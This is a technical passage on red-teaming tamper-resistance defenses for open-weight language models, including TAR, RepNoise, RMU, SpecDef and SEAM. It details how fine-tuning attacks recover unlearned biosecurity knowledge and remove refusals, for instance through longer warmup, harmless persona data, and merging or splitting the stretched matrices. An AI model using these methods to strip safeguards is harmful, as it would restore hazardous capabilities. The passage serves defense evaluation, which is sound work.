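A failed fine-tuning attack needs a positive control, just as a failed image attack does. The original model is often a poor control because it already knows the material, so its score may have little room to rise. A model treated with an older unlearning method that attacks usually undo is a better one. Running the attack on a model that never learned the material measures how much the attack teaches from scratch.

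Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up facts. No model could have learned these facts elsewhere, so a reference model that has never seen them is easy to train. They scored models by extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the evaluator must supply the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25.

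Each attack made one pass through its data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The data came from the facts that the model should have forgotten, from the facts it should have kept, or from both. These are the average scores for a model with three billion weights:

| Model | Before attack | Kept facts | Forgotten facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
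| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 |

The reference model hardly learned the forgotten facts even when the attack trained it on them directly. So when the RMU model's score rose to 0.755, most of that knowledge must have been in the model already. The RMU result also shows that this attack can recover hidden knowledge, which makes its failure on the last model informative. That model went through Forget-Retain Pruning, the researchers' own method, which deletes weights that matter more for the forgotten facts than for the rest. The method also lowered general usefulness, which was 0.499 before the attack, compared with 0.658 for the reference model.

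The RMU row also shows how much the choice of data can matter. Training on the forgotten facts raised the score only to 0.139, even though it seems the most direct way to recover them. An evaluator who stopped there would have judged RMU nearly as robust as the pruned model. Part of the difference may come from the number of steps, because one pass through both sets takes more steps than one pass through the smaller set alone.

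The learning rate and optimizer also need a control. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give no results below 10⁻⁵ for the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model, because its unfiltered counterpart does not learn effectively at lower rates. A blank entry is the right way to report such a case, because readers would count a recorded failure as evidence for filtering.

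Some of the 26 attacks on TAR may have been too weak. Two used Adadelta, an optimizer that people normally run with a learning rate of 1, at rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004, so they may barely have changed the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues report that a few attacks also failed on the older defenses. An attack that fails on every model in a study should not count toward any defense's average.

### Repeating the attack with small changes

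Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests toward noise. They mostly kept each paper's threat model and changed one detail at a time.

The original evaluation of RepNoise used the training examples in a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three original learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

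A re-evaluation of TAR repeated three of the published attacks, each with 1,000 steps and five seeds. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best seed for each attack exceeded 60%. The published figures fell within the range of the five results, so they were accurate, but they came from seeds that favored the defense.

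Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the outcome at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They had missed this because the software that shuffled the data ignored the seeds they had set, so their test attacks used only orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed the fault, TAR still held for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, but beyond that the outcome depended on the seed. They had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the first version of their paper, and reduced the claim to hundreds of steps in the revision.

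The number of seeds an evaluator needs depends on how often an attack succeeds. If a share p of runs succeed, the chance that n runs include at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 20%, five runs miss the weakness about a third of the time, and the evaluator needs 14 runs to find it with 95% probability. The attacker needs five runs on average, which takes little compute if each run is short. Three seeds, the number used in both of the other evaluations of TAR discussed here, are enough to show that results vary but often too few to find the worst result.

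Switching to a standard training program also made attacks on both defenses more reliable. The researchers kept the same model, data and settings, but the programs differed in details such as which tokens counted toward the loss. Evaluators who write their own training program should check it against a widely used one.

The most useful change was to the learning-rate schedule, and it came from examining why runs failed. On TAR, the gradients in the first few steps were extremely large, and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspected that these steps ruined the model before it could relearn anything. They lengthened the warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, from 30 steps to 100, and then let the rate decline gradually instead of holding it constant. The first step of a 100-step warmup uses about a hundredth of the full rate, so even a very large gradient does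 little damage. With these changes, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy every time.

None of the 26 published attacks used a warmup longer than 30 steps. A plot of the loss during one failed run revealed the problem, which ten more attacks with other batch sizes probably would not have done. Fine-tuning attacks resemble adaptive attacks on image classifiers in this respect.

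Evaluators should also try training on harmless data. The RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues recovered much of the harmful behavior with 100 harmless ones. One set of examples gave the model a new persona and tone, and another consisted of ordinary questions and answers that earlier researchers had selected because they weakened safety training. A developer who expects attackers to use only harmful data could miss this kind of attack, and so could a company that screens its customers' training data for harmful content.

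### The same defense at several learning rates

Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning restored WMDP-Bio accuracy in nine defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They stopped each run when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or at 510 steps. Each entry below gives the number of steps, then the final accuracy, both averaged over three seeds. ELM is another unlearning method.

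| Model | Accuracy at start | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

At the lowest rate, TAR appears to work almost perfectly. Accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps, so an evaluator who tested only this rate might report that fine-tuning has no effect. A positive control would not have exposed the problem, because the unprotected model and the ELM model both exceeded 60% accuracy at the same rate. A control shows that a setting can train some model, but a defended model may need a different setting, so the evaluator still has to try several.

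At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, TAR passed 60% accuracy in about 66 steps, compared with 20 for the unprotected model. What had looked like immunity was a delay of 46 steps, or a factor of 3.3. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ the factor is 6.6, because the unprotected model needed only 10 steps and TAR still needed 66. This second factor compares each model at its fastest rate in the sweep, which is how an attacker would train it. It is also less precise, because the researchers appear, from the recorded numbers, to have measured accuracy only every ten steps. Both models might also have learned faster at rates higher than those tested.

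The models started with different scores. The unprotected model had to gain about 12 points to pass 60%, while TAR had to gain 31, so some extra steps would be unsurprising even if TAR did not resist training. Rosati and colleagues reply that every earlier defense eventually reached the target, whatever its starting score. This supports their conclusion that the defenses fail, but it doesn't establish how much they delay an attack.

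ELM and RMU are fairer comparisons because both started with lower scores than TAR. At 10⁻⁵ they needed 23 and 30 steps, while TAR took between two and three times as long. TAR's low starting score therefore explains little of its delay, which is probably due mostly to its training against simulated attacks.

The 60% threshold is also a problem because it is well above the 48.2% that the unprotected model scored at the start, so a run that reaches it has done more than undo the defense. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, RMU is counted as not recovering within 510 steps, but its final accuracy of 55.8% was higher than the unprotected model's starting score. Two other unlearning methods in the study show the same pattern. With a threshold of 48.2%, TAR would be the only one of the nine defenses to have clearly held at the lowest learning rate.

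These results are hard to reconcile with the original evaluation, in which most 500-step attacks at learning rates slightly below and slightly above 3 × 10⁻⁵ left TAR's accuracy near chance. Rosati and colleagues used a newer version of Llama, and their training text or program may also have differed. Neither study isolates the cause. But an attacker can choose any of these, so the faster recovery better indicates how much protection TAR gives.

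### Averages and the strongest run

The main results for TAR are averages over 26 attacks, and an average can hide a reliable way to break the defense. Suppose 24 attacks leave accuracy at 32.5%, and the two that use LoRA restore it to 65%. The average is

$$\frac{24\times 32.5+2\times 65}{26}=35.0$$

which is almost the same as TAR's reported 35.2%. These individual scores are invented, but LoRA did largely break the first version of TAR, and Qi and colleagues point out that only two of the 28 attacks in its evaluation used LoRA.

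The average also depends on how many near-copies of each attack the evaluator includes. Ten more failed runs on the same biology text would make the defense look better without any change to the model. Reporting the strongest run avoids this problem.

Averages can still describe the risk that a user with no bad intentions removes a safeguard by accident, provided that the runs resemble what such users do. Tamirisa and colleagues ran one such test by training the biology version on economics text. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the sweep above showed that TAR changes little at such low rates.

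The report should also give the scores for the removed material and for general ability throughout the strongest runs, so that readers can apply their own threshold and budget. With the full curves for TAR, for example, a reader could find the step at which accuracy passed 48.2% instead of 60%, which they couldn't learn from a single step count or a final score.

### A full sweep or one cheap test

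Testing every combination of five learning rates, two optimizers, three kinds of text, training with and without LoRA, and three seeds takes 180 runs for each model. Chen and colleagues report that their shortest attack on a model with one billion weights takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, 180 runs would take 90 hours. Comparing 30 versions of a defense would take 2,700 hours with full sweeps, but only 15 hours with one run each.

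TamperBench, the shared set of nine attacks on 21 models, is the closest thing to a standard suite. It tunes the attack settings separately for each of the 189 model-attack pairs, so the results for one model don't depend on a learning rate that suits another.

There is a reasonable case for using one low-compute attack with a fixed budget instead. More laboratories can run it, and anyone can repeat it exactly. If every defense faces the same number of steps on the same text, no defense looks better just because its designers searched less hard for attacks. If a defense fails this test, no further runs are necessary.

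But the ranking of defenses can change with the learning rate. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, an unlearning method called GradDiff took 223 steps on average at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 126 for TAR. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, GradDiff took 50 steps and TAR took 66. A test using only the lower rate would have ranked GradDiff first, although its step counts there varied widely between seeds. Designers could also tune a defense to the one rate in the test, much as image defenses can exploit gaps in AutoAttack.

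The low-compute test works best as a first filter. The evaluator can run it on every candidate, discard the failures, and use the saved compute for full sweeps of the few that remain. Within a sweep, trying many settings briefly and continuing only the promising ones also saves time. This is riskier for fine-tuning than for image attacks, because a defense can delay recovery. With TAR, the attacker's loss plateaued for about 500 steps before falling in some runs, so dropping every setting that had made no progress by step 100 could have eliminated the ones that later succeeded.

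Chen and colleagues suggest an even faster screen that requires no attack. In a simple layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input that weight receives. So if a weight's input is active only on forgotten material, fine-tuning on other text leaves that weight almost unchanged, and a deletion there survives. Their measure compares how much an unlearning method changed weights of this kind with how much it changed weights that matter for everything else. Computing it takes 25 seconds for a model with one billion weights.

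They tested the measure on 30 unlearned models. Its rank correlation with the knowledge recovered by their strongest attack was −0.78, so models with higher scores tended to recover less. The correlation was still −0.74 when they left out the models made with their own pruning method. An earlier predictor, the total distance the weights had moved, had a correlation of only −0.36. They acknowledge that the reasoning weakens if the attacker has the forgotten material, since training on it reactivates the inputs in question. All of these attacks used one learning rate and a single pass through the data. A high score may therefore predict only that a model recovers slowly under those settings, and an attacker who trains longer or at a higher rate might still recover the rest of the knowledge.

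## Defenses that slow training without changing what the model knows

A defense can make fine-tuning fail without removing any of the model's knowledge. The attack on the filtered Deep Ignorance models rescaled their query and key weights, which sped up training without changing any answers. A defender can do the reverse by choosing weights that give the same answers but that ordinary training can't improve. This is the closest counterpart to gradient masking in fine-tuning, because the removed behavior can still be recovered but the usual way of searching for it fails.

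### Why high curvature forces small steps

Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the slope of the loss. Curvature is the rate at which that slope changes as the weights move. The simplest case has one weight w and the loss ½κw², where κ is the curvature and the minimum is at zero. The slope is κw, so a step with learning rate η gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\eta\kappa w=(1-\eta\kappa)\,w$$

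A learning rate of 1/κ reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/κ and 2/κ, each step overshoots but still ends closer to the minimum than it began. Above 2/κ, each step ends farther away, and training diverges. For example, if the curvature κ is 2, a learning rate of 1.1 multiplies w by −1.2 at every step.

A large model's loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, but training usually uses a single learning rate, so the most sharply curved direction limits how high that rate can be. Suppose the curvature is 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 0.000001, each step covers only a millionth of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, so halving that distance takes about 693,000 steps.

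Rosati and colleagues built a defense on this effect in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the paper with the learning-rate sweep. They start from standard upper bounds on the number of steps training needs to reach a given loss. For the fastest method that uses only gradients, the bound grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so a millionfold increase in curvature multiplies the bound by 1,000. A particular fine-tuning run may need fewer steps than the bound.

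### The same function with different weights

A model with two weights is enough to show how a defender can raise the curvature for free. Let f(x) = b·a·x, and let the correct output at x = 1 be 1. The loss is ½(ba − 1)², and it is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1. At any such point, the second derivatives and the largest curvature are

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \kappa_{\max}=a^2+b^2$$

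| a | b | Output at x = 1 | Largest curvature | Limit on the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.000002 |

The two versions give the same output for every x. Suppose an attacker wants the output at x = 1 to be 1.1, and trains with a learning rate of 0.5. In the first version, both weights move to 1.05 and the output becomes 1.1025. In the second, b goes from 0.001 to about 50, and the output becomes about 50,000.

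The attacker can undo this by multiplying the two weights together, which gives a single weight of 1, with curvature 1 and a limit of 2. The attacker can then split that weight into 1 and 1 to recover the original model exactly.

Lowering the learning rate also works here. At 0.000001, the second version reaches 1.1 in one step, because the slope for b is a thousand times steeper than before. High curvature therefore doesn't slow this tiny model once the learning rate is right, but it does slow a larger model, in which ordinary weights also have to change and hardly move at such a low rate. The computer may even round their changes to zero.

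Most people fine-tune with Adam, an optimizer that initially moves each weight by about the learning rate, however steep the slope. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam's first step raises the output of the first version by 0.000002 and that of the second by 0.001, so moderate rescaling makes training 500 times faster. With a = 1,000,000 and b = 0.000001, though, the first step would raise the output by about 1, far past the target of 1.1. To stop Adam, a defender has to rescale by a very large factor, and a smaller factor helps the attacker.

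### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues' method, spectral deformation or SpecDef, does the same thing to the weight matrices of a large model. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a number α and inserts a second matrix that shrinks the same directions again:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}\big)\,\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}\big)$$

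Here Σ contains the singular values of the original matrix W, Σ̃ contains the enlarged ones, and U and V are rotations. The right-hand factor corresponds to a = 1000 in the small example, and the left-hand factor to b = 0.001. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the model's largest curvature. The bound rises in proportion to the largest singular value, but it can be weak if the stretched directions line up badly with the rest of the network.

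In most of their tests on language models, they enlarged the top 25 singular values of matrices in five randomly chosen layers. This requires no data or training, and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even when they multiplied the singular values by a billion.

Rosati and colleagues then tried to restore WMDP-Bio accuracy in a Llama model with eight billion weights, after the unlearning method ELM had lowered it. Without SpecDef, the attack raised accuracy above 60% at all five learning rates. With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, every run diverged, most within a few dozen steps. They count a run as diverged when the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next word) on encyclopedia text doubles. When the attack trained the model on harmful requests instead, only a multiplier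 of a million made every run diverge.

Smaller multipliers sometimes helped the attacker, as the two-weight model predicts for Adam. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a model with the RepNoise defense had a harmfulness score of 9.8% after about 2,600 steps of harmful training. When the researchers added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, the score reached 70.5% in about 40 steps, and none of the runs diverged.

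They turned this into an attack on older defenses by giving 20 layers a multiplier of just 10. A model defended with RMU then reached 60% on WMDP-Bio in 23 steps, whereas it had not done so in 510 steps without the multiplier. The undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the gain comes from faster training in general. None of the older defenses had unusually large singular values, so they must slow training in some other way.

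Rosati and colleagues also considered whether the older defenses make gradients noisier, as image defenses with stochastic gradients do. Averaging gradients over more data didn't weaken most of these defenses much. The strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model was an exception. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% in about 200 steps once they used larger batches and combined the gradients of ten batches. They suggest its gradients may have been obfuscated. But if each step used 160 examples instead of the usual 6, the model also trained on far more data, which could explain the result without obfuscation.

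### Which learning rates the tests covered

SpecDef's success at every learning rate tested is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Rosati and colleagues chose the range by finding the rates at which the undefended model learns. The lowest rate in their main tests on Llama was 10⁻⁶. SpecDef makes some gradients much steeper, so the defended model may learn at rates far too low for the undefended model. In a small test network that sorted points into two spirals, Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ after SpecDef.

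Their experiments on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, show that a lower learning rate can help the attacker. They started with a version that could no longer imitate Van Gogh, applied SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000, and tried to restore the style with LoRA. They then measured the shortfall in similarity to Van Gogh-style images, relative to the same attack without SpecDef. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ the shortfall was 10.8%, and the defense appeared to hold. At 10⁻⁶ it was 0.4%, so the attack had recovered the style almost completely. A multiplier of a million kept the shortfall above 9% even at 10⁻⁷.

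The defender can therefore counter a lower learning rate with a larger multiplier, at least until rounding errors damage the model. But an evaluator testing this kind of defense should extend the learning-rate sweep downward until training no longer changes the defended model, regardless of how the undefended model behaves at those rates.

### Optimizers that adjust to curvature

A more direct response is to use an optimizer that estimates the curvature and takes short steps only in directions where it is high. This completely removes the defense on the two-weight model. Dividing each weight's slope by its own curvature (b² for a, and a² for b) and taking half a step moves a from 1000 to 1050 and b from 0.001 to 0.00105. The output becomes 1.1025, the same as in the version with two equal weights.

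It works less well on a large model because U and V rotate the stretched directions, so a steep direction combines thousands of weights. In the spiral network, Rosati and colleagues found that most of the added curvature involved pairs of weights, which an optimizer misses if it keeps one curvature estimate per weight. Even an exact method has trouble when the curvature changes quickly, which SpecDef often causes.

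They tested three such optimizers on the Llama model, each at three learning rates. Every Sophia run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000, and every AdaHessian run diverged at 10,000. Muon did best, still passing 60% accuracy at a multiplier of 1,000 with its highest learning rate. It took an average of 140 steps to do so, compared with 316 without SpecDef, but all of its runs diverged at 100,000. None of these optimizers got around SpecDef at high multipliers, but three learning rates each is a narrow search, for the reason the Stable Diffusion results suggest.

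### Undoing SpecDef

An attacker can undo this defense without a better optimizer. Nothing lies between the two matrices that replace W, so multiplying them together gives W back, apart from small rounding errors, just as multiplying a by b did. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not try to hide the extra matrices, because they had found an attack that works even when a defender hides them.

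A defender could hide them by putting the compensation on the other side of an activation function. ReLU, for instance, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so doubling its input doubles its output. The shrinking can then happen in the next layer, and the attacker has no neighboring pair to multiply. But the attacker can still split the stretched matrix itself. If its largest singular value is M, splitting it into two matrices gives one a value of r and the other M/r. The larger of these is smallest when both equal √M. With k matrices, the best choice is

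$$r^k=M,\qquad r=M^{1/k}$$

A singular value of 10,000 becomes 100 with two matrices, about 22 with three and 10 with four. Under the theorem, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value of an n-layer network from M to its k-th root by adding (k − 1)·n layers. The number of added layers grows linearly with k, while the multiplier the defender needs grows exponentially with k. To force the attacker to use eight matrices per layer instead of four, the defender has to raise M from 10,000 to 100 million.

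Rosati and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with a single stretched layer. The table gives the steps needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 80 for the model without SpecDef or added layers:

| Layers added by the attacker | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| 1 | 130 | diverged | diverged |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | diverged |
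| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The results follow the formula closely. Every run diverged when the multiplier left in each matrix was 1,000 or more, and every run succeeded when it was about 316 or less.

Undoing the defense takes more memory and compute when it covers the whole network, because moderate singular values in many layers multiply together. When SpecDef was applied to every layer of a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the defended model about 4 times larger to overcome a multiplier of 100,000, and 10 times larger for 10 million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An ordinary gaming computer could handle that, but the same increase for a very large model would require a lot of expensive hardware.

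A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. If the training data have a limited size and the activation functions are not unusually steep, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defense that works by raising the curvature without changing the model's function must therefore act on those matrices, which the attacker can split. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling training speed cannot secure a model against a capable attacker. The theorems concern singular values and curvature, so the evidence that splitting the matrices makes training fast again comes from the experiments.

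The attack resembles the change of variables that Athalye and colleagues used on image defenses, but it is easier to apply to weights. An adversarial image still has to pass through the original defense, whereas someone fine-tuning a downloaded model can compute new matrices directly from the old ones and never has to convert them back.

### Checks that expose the obstruction

Training the model on something harmless, such as summarizing news articles, would quickly reveal SpecDef. If the model can't learn that either, its failure to relearn virology isn't evidence that it has forgotten virology. Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that their method prevents training on all data, and they hope later versions can target particular material.

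They also ran what was in effect a control, applying SpecDef to a Llama model that had not gone through unlearning and that scored about 51% on the biology questions. With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, every run diverged, as in the unlearned model. At 10,000, the attack left accuracy between 17% and 25%. The usual measure would therefore count this model as resistant to relearning, even though it already had the knowledge.

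An evaluator can also compare the model's outputs just before and after the last stage of the defense. If fine-tuning worked before that stage and fails after it, but the answers stay the same, the stage has obstructed training without removing knowledge. Training-free attacks should then work as well as before. SpecDef, for example, changed WMDP-Bio accuracy by at most 0.1 points. If earlier versions of the model are unavailable, the evaluator can calculate the singular values instead. The largest was about 15 in the ordinary Llama model and the older defenses.

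The score after the attack is misleading on its own because it stays low in every run. The definition of fine-tuning resistance excludes runs that ruin the model, so SpecDef passes against every attack that ends in divergence. It fails if the evaluator includes an attack that first multiplies neighboring matrices together.

Random changes to the weights don't help an attacker here. In the two-weight model, adding 0.001 to b doubles the output. Rosati and colleagues tried simple rescaling and lower-precision storage as attacks, and both immediately made the model unstable. This instability is also a problem for honest users, many of whom compress open models to run them on cheaper hardware.

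### SEAM: tying harmful training to general damage

Harmless fine-tuning doesn't expose every obstruction. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM so that a model can still learn harmless tasks but loses its general abilities when someone trains it on harmful ones. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. A small training step on harmful examples changes the ordinary loss by about

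$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_h,g_b)$$

If the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses point in similar directions, their cosine is positive, and a training step on harmful data lowers the ordinary loss too. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine negative, so that the same step raises the ordinary loss. With gradients of length 2 and 3, a learning rate of 0.01 and a cosine of −0.5, each step on harmful data raises the ordinary loss by 0.03.

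SEAM has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable. Calculating how the cosine depends on the weights would normally require all the second derivatives, so SEAM estimates this dependence by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

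Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, where it lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the defended model scored 94.4% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 17.3% on arithmetic problems, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the undefended model. They then trained the defended model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. At the highest learning rate, its general score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. The general score hardly fell without the cosine term, so that term causes the damage.

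The SEAM paper counts an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%. No attack in its main comparison met this condition, but one in another experiment did. In that experiment, the defense was built with seven categories of harmful content and attacked with the rest. At the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score was 11.7% and the general score 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack.

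An attacker can also mix ordinary data into the harmful data to protect the model's general abilities. Unless the gradients of the loss on harmful data and the loss on ordinary data point in exactly opposite directions, some direction lowers both losses. With a cosine of −0.9, a small step halfway between the two downhill directions lowers each loss about 22% as much as a step of the same length aimed at that loss alone. Wang and colleagues tried a mixture with 20% harmful examples. The general score stayed at 50.8%, so the model did not self-destruct, and the harmfulness score rose to 9.5%, just below their threshold. They report that SEAM also withstood an attack that added a term for ordinary performance, but they leave for future work attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities.

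SEAM and SpecDef have different weaknesses. SEAM changes what the model does with harmful requests and has no extra matrices to merge, so an attacker has to find a better training procedure. But it doesn't remove the underlying knowledge either, as Kuo and colleagues concluded from their training-free attacks. If the model self-destructs, the attacker loses only one training run and can start again from the intact downloaded copy.

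### The case for obstruction as friction

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, from security, where someone is. They recommend controlling the speed of training only for safety. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails may accidentally weaken its refusals, and a model in reinforcement learning may drift toward harmful behavior because that behavior earns a higher reward. Nobody in either case is searching the weights for a stretched matrix, so a defense that a determined attacker could remove in minutes may still prevent the accident. Developers may also want to use such a defense to show that they took reasonable precautions, which could limit their liability.

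On the evidence so far, SEAM fits this purpose better than SpecDef. If a customer's data contain a lot of harmful material, SEAM produces a broken model, which the customer will notice, instead of a fluent and harmful one. SpecDef also blocks legitimate training, so customers would soon look for a way around it. A script that merges the extra matrices could become a normal part of preparing the model for training, and the protection against accidents would then disappear.

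The case for these defenses is weaker against deliberate, low-effort misuse. SpecDef with a high multiplier would stop someone who knows only how to run a standard training program, but only until someone more skilled repairs the model and shares the new weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest combining SpecDef with other defenses to make repair harder. In their tests, a model already treated with GradDiff, an unlearning method, needed a smaller multiplier before every training run diverged. They don't expect the added difficulty to stop a government that wants to develop weapons.
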